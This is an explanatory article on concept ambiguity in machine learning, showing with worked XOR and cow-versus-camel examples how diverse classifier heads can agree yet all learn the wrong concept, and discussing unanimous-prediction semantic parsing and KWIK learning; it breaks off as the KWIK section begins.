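# When diverse classifier heads agree and all have learned the wrong concept

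## Concept ambiguity and the use of several classifier heads

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns a rule for sorting inputs into categories from examples that people have labelled. Because the examples are finite, more than one rule may fit them. Concept ambiguity occurs when two or more rules fit the labelled examples but give different answers on new inputs. One family of methods looks for concept ambiguity by training several classifiers on the same labels, rewarding them for answering differently on new unlabelled inputs, and treating disagreement as a sign that a person should clarify the task. Whether agreement means that the task needs no clarification depends on which rules the classifiers could have learned.

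### A parable about tanks

The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the army photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks half hidden behind the trees, and trained a neural network to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The network succeeded, even on photographs held out from training, but it failed completely on a new batch from the same wood. Someone finally noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the pictures without them on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

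The story is best taken as a parable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called it a "legend", and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes years of searching that turned up no primary source, only retellings that contradict one another. In some the tanks stand in sunshine, in others under cloud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attributed the failure to differences in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film, and another teller blames the different angles of morning and afternoon shadows. Gwern concludes that the episode probably never happened, and that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin gives a similar account in an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He recalls standing up after a talk in Los Angeles about a network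 that detected tanks and remarking that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one.

Better-documented cases have the same structure. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point to a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect drains, and its accuracy then drops on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be useful.

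### Terms

In the parable, the labelled photographs are the source data. The new photographs on which the army wants to use the network, usually without labels, are the target data. "Tank" is the intended concept, the rule that the people who supplied the labels wanted the system to learn. "Sunny day" is a rival concept, a different rule that also fits every source label, so nobody can tell from the labels which one the army meant. Holding back half of the photographs for testing does not help, because tanks and sunny days coincide in that half too.

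*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) gives this coincidence a measure, the spurious ratio. Write c(x) for the answer of the intended concept on an input x, and h(x) for the answer of a rival. For a distribution D of inputs,

spurious ratio of h on D = the probability that h(x) = c(x), for x drawn from D.

In a task with two categories, a ratio of 0.5 means that the rival's answers don't help predict the intended ones, and a ratio of 0 means that they are always the opposite. A ratio of 1 on the source data is a complete spurious correlation, meaning that the rival matches the intended concept on every source example. No source label then contradicts the rival, whereas at 0.95 a few would, and training could in principle use them.

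The networks discussed here have an encoder e, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and one or more heads that share it. A head is a small classifier that maps the features to a label. The head class G is the set of functions a head can compute, for example all linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A concept c is expressible if some head g in G matches it on all source and target data, meaning g(e(x)) = c(x) for every source and target input x.

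Heads may be unable to express a concept because the features lack the necessary information. If the encoder reduced each photograph to its average brightness, for example, no head could detect the tanks. The features may also contain the information in a form that the head class cannot use, as when the answer depends on a combination of features that no weighted sum captures. A complete spurious correlation hides either problem during training, because a head that computes the rival concept makes no errors on the source data. With a partial correlation, the exceptions might have shown up as errors that training could not remove.

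An input is conceptually ambiguous when the concepts that fit the labels give different answers for it. Such an input can look ordinary, like a tank under a grey sky. A photograph of a tank in snow may be novel, because nothing in the source data resembles it, but it is not ambiguous if every concept that fits the labels gives the same answer.

### Asking which concept the labels meant

In research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, the idea goes by several names. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, calls it "inductive ambiguity". A person who looked at the tank photographs might notice that the labels could refer to tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and ask which was meant. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the questions that learning programs ordinarily ask. Suppose a program has settled on brightness. With ordinary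 querying, it would refine the boundary by showing the user random patches of intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the program is doing, answers "not a tank" each time, and the program ends up with a more exact threshold for the wrong concept. One possible remedy Yudkowsky mentions is to block the concept that the program has already learned and check whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data. Later methods with several heads did something similar.

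The 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, treats the problem more technically. In that agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight topics, taking the name from a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In their tank example, the training set shows Soviet tanks in the sun and American tanks under cloud. They want a classifier that can detect that its training set has no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask the user about them.

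Taylor and colleagues consider a Bayesian approach. A Bayesian classifier spreads its confidence over many possible settings of its internal variables. If one of those variables tracks how much light levels matter to the classification, the classifier becomes uncertain about a tank in the wrong weather without any added mechanism, and the uncertainty can trigger a question. "The trick is having the right variables", they write, adding that this is quite difficult in practice. The point applies well beyond Bayesian classifiers, because a system with no variable for something relevant cannot be uncertain about it.

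Taylor and colleagues also discuss KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, classifies an input only when all of them agree, and otherwise refers the input to a person. KWIK's guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule lies in the class of functions being considered. Without it, they point out, the right hypothesis might not be in the plausible set at all, an objection that came up again in 2017. They would like a procedure that flags its own predictions when none of its hypotheses models the data well. They cite an "agnostic" form of KWIK that handles some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the hypotheses are linear.

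Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong came to the problem through a broader one he calls "model splintering", in which the features or concepts behind a goal break down as the world, or a system's model of it, changes. "Concept extrapolation" repairs this by extending the old concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate both with the definition of death. For a long time a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain went together, so a stopped heart served well enough as the definition. Surgery then made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two following, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. On this account, nearly all human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features, and problems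 arise when those features stop occurring together. Concept ambiguity is the narrower case in which the features are correlated in the source data but not in the target data.

### Heads that training pushes apart

Training an ordinary network does not reveal this ambiguity, because it produces only one rule, typically one that relies on the most salient features. Lee and colleagues argue that training several networks separately and comparing them does not solve the problem, because each is still biased towards simple functions. They therefore use a diversity objective, a training term that rewards heads for giving different answers on target data while they still fit the source data. Their method favours heads whose answers are statistically independent.

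The running example has cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to classify by animal and another by background, and both are perfect on the source data. They disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, and one human label for that picture is enough to show which head to keep. The approach is appealing in practice because it turns a general worry about the labels into a question about a particular picture, and nobody has to guess the rival concept in advance.

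Heads agree or disagree only relative to the target inputs they are given, because these unlabelled data determine which features would give different labels. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong describes images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Zero over zero is labelled "zero", and one over one is labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the images, so a rule could rest on any of hundreds of features. If the unlabelled images include many with a zero over a one, the useful candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit". If they include digits pieced together from mismatched halves, other candidates become relevant. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) again learn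 a set of concepts where a complete spurious correlation leaves the right one undetermined.

### Three situations behind an agreement

Suppose the heads fit the source data perfectly and have been trained to differ, but still give the same answer on every target input. Someone who sees this result may be in any of three situations.

1. **No rival concept differs from the intended one on these target inputs.** All the new photographs of tanks come from sunny days and all the empty woods from cloudy ones. The heads' answers are correct, whichever concept they compute, although a later photograph could still expose the difference.
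2. **A rival concept differs, and the heads can express both concepts.** Some of the new tanks stand under cloud, and the features record both vehicles and light. A pair of disagreeing heads exists, but training did not find it, perhaps because the diversity objective was too weak.
3. **A rival concept differs, but the intended concept is not expressible.** Some of the new tanks stand under cloud, and the features record only light. Every head classifies by brightness, and every head misses the cloudy tanks.

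People usually take agreement among the heads to mean that no rival concept would give different predictions. Lee and colleagues come close to this view when they observe that their heads will not diversify if only one function can achieve low training loss. Their observation is sound, but it is that a lack of ambiguity leads to agreement, and the usual view needs the converse, that agreement implies a lack of ambiguity.

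The consistent set, also known as the version space, is all the functions in a class that fit the source data. Here the class is everything that some head can compute from the given features. Agreement on a target input guarantees the right answer if the intended concept is in this class and every function in the consistent set agrees. The intended concept fits the source labels by definition, so if a head can express it, it belongs to the consistent set, and any answer the whole set shares is also its answer. Agreement among two heads, or twenty, doesn't establish the second condition, because they are only a sample of the set.

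A diversity objective affects how well the heads cover the consistent set. More heads, a stronger push for diversity and longer training can all improve that coverage, but they cannot add a concept that the shared features and the head class exclude. If the intended concept is inexpressible, a more thorough search makes agreement look better founded without correcting the answers. An inexpressible concept does not always produce agreement, however. If the heads can express several rival concepts, they may split among them and prompt a question to a human, whose answers may show that no head is right. The dangerous case is when all the functions the heads can reach give the same wrong answers.

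Accuracy on source data cannot reveal that the heads have all learned the wrong concept, because that concept fits the source data perfectly. Disagreement between the heads cannot reveal it either. Lee and colleagues normally choose which target inputs a person should label by ranking them by how much the heads' predictions differ, and this ranking gives no information when the heads fully agree. They also describe labelling a random subset of the target data, which they consider much less efficient because many of the labels go to inputs on which the heads agree. However, an observer needs labels on those inputs to detect a false agreement.

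## Two small examples in which every head agrees and is wrong

Heads that share an encoder can agree and be wrong even after an exhaustive search through everything they can compute. Examples A and B are invented for illustration and are small enough to check by hand. In Example A, the features contain all the information the intended concept requires, but the heads are too simple to use it. In Example B, the encoder has discarded the one feature that matters.

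### Example A: the head class is too narrow

A staircase light often has two switches, one at each end of the stairs, and flipping either one changes the light. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Let u be 1 if the lower switch is up and 0 if it is down, and define v the same way for the upper switch. The intended concept is "exactly one of u and v is 1", or exclusive-or (XOR). Someone records what the light does in three of the four positions but never tries both switches up. The source data are (0,0) with the label 0, and (1,0) and (0,1) with the label 1. The target data include (1,1), for which the intended answer is 0.

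A linear head computes a score, w1·u + w2·v + b, and outputs 1 if the score is above 0 and 0 if it is below. To fit the three labels, its weights must satisfy three conditions:

- b < 0, from (0,0)
- w1 + b > 0, from (1,0)
- w2 + b > 0, from (0,1)

The score at (1,1) is w1 + w2 + b, which is the same number as

(w1 + b) + (w2 + b) − b.

The two brackets are positive by the conditions, and −b is positive because b is negative. The score at (1,1) is therefore above 0, so every linear head that fits the source data outputs 1 there, although the right answer is 0.

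The consistent set is infinite, since any negative b works as long as w1 and w2 are both larger than −b. All of these heads compute the same function, "at least one of u and v is 1". Two binary features allow 16 functions, and the three source labels rule out all but two, "at least one" and "exactly one". A linear head can compute only "at least one", so training a thousand heads would give the same function every time.

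A diversity objective cannot make the heads disagree at (1,1) while they still have to fit the source data. A head with w1 = 1, w2 = −1 and b = −0.5 outputs 0 at (1,1), but it also outputs 0 at (0,1), where the label is 1. The heads' confidence doesn't reveal the error either. With w1 = w2 = 1 and b = −0.5, the score is 0.5 on the two examples with the label 1, and 1.5 at (1,1). The sigmoid function converts these scores to probabilities of 62% and 82%, so the head is more confident in its error than in its correct answers of "on". The same holds for every head in the consistent set, because w1 and w2 are both positive and turning on the second switch raises the score.

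No linear classifier can compute XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this result, one of the best known about neural networks, in a 1969 book on perceptrons, early networks that in their simplest form are single linear classifiers. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter from a university course, gives two proofs. The first derives a contradiction from the inequalities above and the extra requirement that the score at (1,1) be below 0. In the second, the four inputs are the corners of a square. The two corners with the answer 0 lie at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the two with the answer 1 lie at opposite ends of the other. The diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5), so no straight line can have one pair on each side. Of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, only XOR and its negation cannot be computed by a linear classifier.

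The failure is easy to see when all four inputs have labels. The course chapter trains a perceptron on them for 100 rounds, and it makes errors in every round. Example A differs only in that the source data lack the fourth input. A linear classifier still can't label all four inputs correctly, but it no longer makes the training errors that would have revealed this.

### Adding a feature to Example A

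The heads in Example A would disagree if they had one more feature, the product uv, which is 1 only when both switches are up. XOR equals u + v − 2uv, so a linear head can compute it once uv is available. For example, two heads with w1 = w2 = 1 and b = −0.5 would disagree when both switches are up if one had a weight of 0 on uv and the other had a weight of −2.

| Input (u, v) | Source label | Score with weight 0 on uv | Score with weight −2 on uv |
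|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5, output 0 | −0.5, output 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5, output 1 | 0.5, output 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5, output 1 | 0.5, output 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1.5, output 1 | −0.5, output 0 |

Both heads fit the source data and they disagree at (1,1), so a person would be asked about the right input, and one answer would settle which head is correct. The extra feature does not guarantee that training finds both heads. Since uv is 0 on every source example, ordinary training leaves its weight at its initial value. If that value is near 0, all the heads still output 1 at (1,1). A diversity objective can now make them disagree, because changing the weight on uv changes the output at (1,1) without changing any output on the source data.

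A more flexible head would work as well as an extra feature from the encoder, because u and v already contain the necessary information and the head could compute the useful combination itself. The course chapter builds XOR from u and v with one intermediate layer. One unit in that layer detects "at least one", another detects "not both", and the output unit requires both conditions.

Making the head class large enough to contain every function avoids this problem but makes agreement useless for another reason. Linear heads on u, v and uv already form such a class, since they can compute all 16 functions of the two switches. As *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, points out, a learner that considers all Boolean functions can conclude nothing about examples it has not seen. For any unlabelled input, half of the functions that fit the labels output 1 and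 half output 0. Ten switches have 1,024 positions, and someone who had labelled 1,000 of them would still have to label the other 24. Agreement on unlabelled inputs is possible only because the class leaves some functions out, and the intended concept may be one of them.

### Example B: the encoder has lost the feature

In the earlier example of cows and camels, let a be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let b now be the background, 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The intended concept is the animal. Half of the source images show cows, all on grass, and half show camels, all on sand. The encoder keeps only b.

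A head on this encoder receives a single binary number, so it can compute only four functions: always "cow", always "camel", "cow if grass" and "cow if sand". The source labels rule out all but "cow if grass". Suppose the target data are 1,000 images, 250 for each combination of animal and background.

| Animal | Background | Images | Output of every head that fits | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
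| Cow | Grass | 250 | Cow | 0 |
| Cow | Sand | 250 | Camel | 250 |
| Camel | Grass | 250 | Cow | 250 |
| Camel | Sand | 250 | Camel | 0 |

The heads agree on all 1,000 images and are wrong on 500. Their overall accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, and their worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group of inputs where a classifier does worst) is zero. If only 100 of the 1,000 images had an unusual background, the heads would make 100 errors and still agree on every image. The agreement rate therefore gives no information about the error rate, which is a problem for any error bound that relies on failing to find disagreement.

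In Example B, a more flexible head does not help. A head that computes any function g outputs g(b) on an image, so it must give the same answer for a cow on grass and a camel on grass. Half of the 500 grass images show cows and half show camels, so either answer is wrong on 250 of them, and the same is true of the sand images. Every possible head therefore makes exactly 500 errors on these target data, even one trained on the correct target labels.

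### Telling a narrow head class from a missing feature

A feature is missing if two inputs with different intended answers have identical features. In Example B, a cow on grass and a camel on grass have identical features, so no function of the features can give both the right answer. In Example A, the four switch positions have four different pairs of features, so a lookup table could compute XOR. The heads fail to compute it only because they are restricted to linear functions.

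If the head class is too narrow, one can add a layer to the heads or supply a feature such as uv, but a missing feature requires a different encoder or access to the original image.

A few target labels would reveal either problem by leaving the consistent set empty. In Example A, no linear head fits all four labels once (1,1) is labeled correctly. In Example B, if one camel on grass is labeled, its label contradicts those of the cows on grass, which have the same feature. Refitting with a very flexible head can tell the two problems apart, because the errors disappear in Example A but remain in Example B.

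The consistent set can be empty because the class cannot express the intended concept or because a single label is wrong. The textbook section draws the first conclusion but warns about the second possibility. *Concept Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, assumes that the class contains the target concept, so it treats an empty set as a sign of inconsistent training data. Someone who shared that assumption might discard the correct label at (1,1) as a mistake.

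### The assumption that both examples break

The same lecture notes state that if all the hypotheses that fit the data agree on a new instance, the "classification must be correct". That inference fails here. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) proves a guarantee of this kind for a system that answers only when all consistent models agree, but it assumes that the family of models contains the true one. Examples A and B don't contradict the proof, because the true rule is outside the class in both.

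A class can contain a hypothesis with perfect accuracy on the source data without containing the true rule. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines a class as realizable if, for every concept that might be the true one, it contains a hypothesis that makes no errors whatever the input distribution. "At least one switch is up" does not meet this requirement, because although it makes no errors on the three source positions, it makes errors on any distribution that includes the fourth.

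More data of the same kind would not help. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) notes that when realizability fails, training cannot reach the truth even with infinite data. A million more records of the staircase light would not change what the heads had learned if no record showed both switches up at once.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) identified the realizability assumption as one of the main problems with KWIK learning. KWIK's guarantees hold for small finite sets of models and for linear models with few features. Example A uses linear models with two features, so KWIK can handle the class, but the class doesn't contain the true rule. MIRI doubted that realizability would hold in practice, because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, which is smaller than the universe.

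MIRI also considered a weaker requirement, the "grain of truth". Let P(f) be the probability that a correct prior would give to a rule f, and Q(f) the probability that the learner gives it. The requirement is that

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f,

where k is a fixed number. The learner may badly underrate the true rule, by a factor of up to k, but it may not exclude it. A learner that considers only linear heads gives XOR a probability of exactly 0, and no value of k can repair that if P gives XOR any chance at all.

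### Ensembles that agree on an error

Comparable failures appear in work on ensembles, groups of models whose spread people use to measure uncertainty. A standard decomposition splits a prediction's expected error into three parts: noise in the data, bias (the distance between the average model and the truth), and variance (the scatter of the models around their average). The failures occur because an ensemble's spread reflects only variance. For the heads of Example A, the squared error at (1,1) is 1 and the noise and variance are both 0, so the whole error is bias.

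Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the common methods of estimating a model's uncertainty about its own predictions leave out bias. They train an ensemble of neural networks on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. On the left, where the data have almost no noise, the networks systematically miss the true curve, yet their predictions differ little from one another. The ensemble counts the error as noise in the data, which would suggest to a user that further training could not reduce it.

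The cause in that experiment differs from the one in Example A. Jiménez and colleagues separate two kinds of bias. Approximation error arises when the truth is outside the class. Estimation bias arises when the truth is inside the class, but limited data and regularization (pressure towards simpler functions during training) keep the models from reaching it. Their curve illustrates estimation bias, which is closer to a failed search than to an inexpressible concept. They also argue that approximation error vanishes for many deep networks, because these can approximate practically any function.

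This last point is a serious objection to Example A as a model of modern systems, but it applies to networks that learn freely from the raw input. Linear heads on a fixed encoder form a much smaller class of functions, however large the encoder is. And if the encoder has discarded the information a head needs, as in Example B, a more flexible head doesn't help.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) is more favourable to such methods. It proves that if a model's spread meets a certain calibration condition, the spread cannot also encode bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. The source data in Examples A and B cannot be used to check calibration where it matters, because they contain no staircase with both switches up and no cow on sand.

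The consequences of a wrong model class can also be mild. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026), which presents software for fitting many sets of parameters to one scientific model, tests an ensemble whose equations for the production of thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, are deliberately wrong. The ten adjustable parameters compensated for much of the mistake, and the ensemble still fit its training data closely. But its 95% prediction intervals covered the true curve at only 31–48% of time points. Its predicted start times for clotting were 5–9% too late, while its estimates of another quantity were within 0.3–2.5% of the truth, closer than with the correct equations. The paper calls this "graceful degradation". It is possible here because a predicted quantity can be slightly wrong, whereas a head that has learned the background instead of the animal misclassifies a cow on sand.

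### How agreement should change a person's beliefs

Heads may agree because no rival concept differs on the target data, because a rival differs but training failed to find the disagreement, or because the intended concept is inexpressible. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives these situations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training, and that the chance of complete agreement is 0.95 if no rival differs, 0.05 if there is a disagreement to find, and 0.9 if the intended concept is inexpressible. The 0.95 is below 1 because stray training errors can make heads disagree, and the 0.9 because heads can split among several wrong concepts.

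Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of agreement and divides by the total:

- no rival differs: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- training missed the disagreement: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
- the intended concept is inexpressible: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The total is 0.67, so the probabilities after agreement are about 0.71, 0.02 and 0.27. Agreement nearly rules out a missed disagreement. The person is right to feel more confident in the heads, since the chance that no rival differs has risen from 0.5 to 0.71, but the chance that the heads could never have learned the intended concept has also risen, from 0.2 to 0.27.

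The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | No rival differs | Training missed the disagreement | Intended concept inexpressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After agreement, original numbers | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Search never misses a disagreement | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Heads agree only 30% of the time if the concept is inexpressible | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
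| Prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Making the search perfect helps very little, because the original search was already good. The other two changes matter far more. If heads without access to the intended concept usually split among several wrong ones, agreement is evidence against inexpressibility. With the original priors, agreement makes inexpressibility more likely only if the chance that such heads agree is above about 0.61. In the last row, the person seriously doubted the encoder from the start, and after agreement an inexpressible concept is the most likely explanation.

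Training more heads has much the same effect as a better search. In some settings, more agreement even lowers confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a hypothetical Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, an additive makes the test positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. With repeated positive results, the probability of a British origin rises to about 95% after five tests and then falls towards 50%. A test with a 30% error rate is unlikely to give a long run of positives, so the longer the run, the more likely it is that the pot contains the additive.

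Gunn and colleagues apply the same mathematics to witnesses who identify a suspect in a police line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Heads would follow this pattern if those with a good encoder made occasional unrelated errors, while those with a poor one always agreed. In Example B the heads always agree because only one function fits the labels, so perfect agreement could then be evidence that the encoder is poor.

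A blog post that plays on the paper's title, *Too good to be true*, objects that the conclusion about line-ups probably depends on assuming independence and that the paper contains no data from real line-ups. The six illustrative numbers about heads are open to a similar complaint. But whatever the priors, agreement multiplies the odds of "no rival differs" against "inexpressible" by the ratio of the two chances of agreement, here 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so the odds barely change.

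Labels on target inputs can change those odds substantially. Suppose an inexpressible concept would make the heads wrong on half of the target images, as in Example B. If a person labels five randomly chosen images and the heads are right on all five, the probability that the concept is inexpressible falls from 0.27 to about 0.01. If the heads would be wrong on only 2% of the images, the same result lowers the probability only to about 0.25.

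## A semantic parser that answers only when all consistent models agree

In Examples A and B, the heads agreed and were wrong because their class excluded the true rule. If the class includes the true rule and every function in it that fits the labels gives the same answer to a new input, that answer must be correct. Khani and colleagues built a working system on this guarantee, and it is the strongest case for trusting agreement.

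The system translates a question in ordinary language into a formal query that a database can run, a task called semantic parsing. It outputs either a translation or "don't know". For a question like "How many painkillers should I take?", a refusal does less harm than a mistake.

### The unanimity principle

The system treats a question as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and a query as a bag of symbols called predicates. For example, "area of Ohio" should become {area, OH}. A mapping M assigns each word zero or more predicates, and a question's translation is the sum of its words' predicates. The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries, so they don't show which word produced which predicate.

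The consistent set C contains every mapping in the family that reproduces all the training examples. A question is safe if all the mappings in C translate it the same way. The unanimity principle is to return that translation for safe questions and "don't know" for all others.

As with heads, a unanimous answer is correct because the true mapping, M*, is in C. M* belongs to the family by assumption, and it reproduces the training examples because their labels are correct.

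The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that realizability holds, and that the system consults all of C rather than a sample of it. It assumes nothing about where the questions come from. Someone who chose the training questions maliciously could leave few questions safe to answer, but could not cause a wrong answer. No system with the same family could safely answer more questions, because on any unsafe question two mappings in C disagree and either might be the true one.

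El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, had already analysed the same rule for classifiers. If the set of possible classifiers is finite, the share of inputs on which the rule abstains shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The set of linear classifiers is infinite, and for some data distributions any learner that guarantees zero errors with them must abstain on every input.

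El-Yaniv and Wiener also give an exact test for whether all consistent linear classifiers agree on a new input. The test adds the input to the training data, once with each label, and checks whether a linear classifier can still fit everything. If only one label allows a fit, all the consistent classifiers output that label. In Example A, a line can fit the label 1 at (1,1) but not the label 0, so the test returns 1. This answer is wrong only because realizability fails, since the test covers the whole infinite set of consistent classifiers.

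### Working out "area of Ohio"

Suppose the training data consist of three questions:

- "cities in Iowa", with the query {city, IA}
- "cities in Ohio", with the query {city, OH}
- "area of Iowa", with the query {area, IA}

"Iowa" must map to IA and "Ohio" must map to OH. The predicate "city" could come from "cities" or from "in", and the predicate "area" could come from "area" or from "of". Four mappings therefore fit the data.

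| Source of the predicate "city" | Source of the predicate "area" | Output for "area of Ohio" | Output for "area in Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cities" | "area" | area, OH | area, OH |
| "cities" | "of" | area, OH | OH |
| "in" | "area" | area, OH | area, city, OH |
| "in" | "of" | area, OH | city, OH |

The system answers "area of Ohio" without determining which of the four mappings is true, and it abstains on "area in Ohio". The answer to "area of Ohio" also follows from arithmetic on the examples. Adding "cities in Ohio" to "area of Iowa" and subtracting "cities in Iowa" leaves the words "area of Ohio", and the same steps on the queries leave {area, OH}.

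### Why two mappings can be enough

Real training sets leave too many mappings to list. To check unanimity, Khani and colleagues first give each predicate a random weight, which turns every translation into a single number. They then find the largest and smallest numbers that any mapping in C produces. If the two are equal, the mappings agree. This requires solving two optimization problems for every question, which can be very slow when the mappings must consist of whole numbers.

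They therefore relax the family so that words can contribute fractions of a predicate. The relaxed set contains all of C plus other mappings. Since more mappings have to agree, fewer questions may count as safe, but the answers remain correct.

In the Ohio example, let "cities" contribute a fraction p of the predicate "city" and "in" the remaining 1 − p. Let "area" contribute a fraction q of the predicate "area" and "of" the remaining 1 − q. The consistent mappings now fill a square, with p and q each between 0 and 1. For "area of Ohio", the amount of "area" is q + (1 − q), which is 1 for every mapping in the square. For "in Ohio", the amount of "city" is 1 − p, so two mappings give the same output only if they have the same p, which almost never happens when both are picked at random from a region of the square.

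Their Proposition 3 generalizes this. One mapping comes from the relaxed set, and a second is drawn at random from a ball around the first that lies inside the set and has the same dimension as the set. For any finite list of test questions, with probability 1, every mapping in the relaxed set agrees on each question where these two agree. Training then takes one linear program and a random draw, and answering a question means comparing two outputs.

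The result requires the relaxed set to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and the outputs to change linearly with the mapping. Then any disagreement in the set also appears in the small ball. The original four mappings lack this property. The first two mappings in the table translate "in Ohio" as {OH}, while the other two add "city", so a pair drawn from the four can agree by chance.

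The guarantee does not extend to two neural heads that training has pushed apart. The networks that fit a set of labels generally don't form a convex set, so a network's neighbours may all agree with it while a distant network that fits equally well disagrees. Training also doesn't draw heads at random from the whole set. Linear heads on a fixed encoder come closer to meeting the guarantee's conditions, because those that fit the source data do form a convex set. But a label depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls, so two such heads can give different scores and the same label while a third gives the other label.

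For linear heads, one could use El-Yaniv and Wiener's exact test, but it may lead to too many refusals to be practical. If the encoder outputs 2,048 features and there are 1,000 labelled examples, a linear classifier can typically fit those examples and a new input with either label, so the system would refuse nearly every input. A few trained heads will agree much more often, because training is more likely to produce some of the consistent functions than others, but their agreement doesn't prove that their answer is correct.

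### The experiments

Khani and colleagues first tested the system on artificial data, built so that the true mapping was in the family. The data had 50 words and 20 predicates, with each word contributing up to two predicates. They generated 120 training and 50 test examples of 5 to 10 words each. The exact method and its two relaxations (one allows fractions, the looser one also allows negative amounts) made no errors. The relaxations answered fewer questions at first, but all three methods could answer every question once they had enough data.

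Khani and colleagues compared unanimous prediction with a single best-fitting mapping that answered only when its outputs were close to whole numbers. They drew random subsets of the training examples and looked for the ones that most favoured each method. Unanimous prediction made no errors on any subset, but on some subsets the single mapping made errors however strict its threshold was. In the noise test, an adversary could add or delete a limited number of predicates in the training queries, and the system kept every mapping that fit the data within that limit. It still made no errors, but it answered fewer questions as the limit rose.

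The more interesting test used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions were false for this dataset, but precision, the share of answers that are correct, was still 100% at every training-set size they tried. With the full training set, the system recovered the right predicates for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, the predicates fit together in only one way, so it produced complete queries for 59% of the test questions. The best conventional parser of the time had 91.1% precision and recall.

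### What success with a wrong family shows

The GeoQuery result shows that unanimity can work when realizability fails, but the size and kind of failure matter. The parser gave complete queries for 59% of 280 questions, or about 165 answers. If its true error rate were 1.8%, it would still get all of them right about one time in twenty. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the experiment did not include a change like the one from cows on grass to cows on sand.

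Khani and colleagues had also fitted the family of mappings to the domain. "Largest" means "longest" in "largest river" and "biggest" in "largest city", which no mapping of single words can express. Suppose the training data were "river", "city" and "largest river", with the queries {river}, {city} and {longest, river}. Only one mapping of single words fits these data, and it translates "largest city" as {longest, city}. The system would return this wrong answer as guaranteed correct. They avoided the problem by using pairs of adjacent words as the units. The training data do not contain the unit "largest city", so the system outputs "don't know".

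They made that repair because they knew about the double meaning. Training data that include both "largest river" and "largest city" can also reveal such a problem, because no mapping of single words then fits all the examples. The 600 training questions came from the same source as the test questions, so most common conflicts had a chance to appear, but none would appear under a complete spurious correlation. Even a visible conflict may not help, because the GeoQuery system removed as noise any training examples that the best-fitting mapping could not reproduce. This could discard a correct label, as in Example A.

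The looser relaxation, which allows negative amounts, suited GeoQuery better than the one that allows only fractions. In GeoQuery, the predicate "all:e" appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. A family in which words can only add predicates cannot express this. With negative amounts, an end-of-sentence marker can add "all:e" and a proper noun can subtract it. Loosening the family therefore brought it closer to the true mapping, although in the theory loosening can only reduce the number of answers.

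### KWIK learning, step by step

In the GeoQuery experiment the system learned once and then answered. "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning applies the same idea to a learner that can ask for labels as it goes. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define it as a game:

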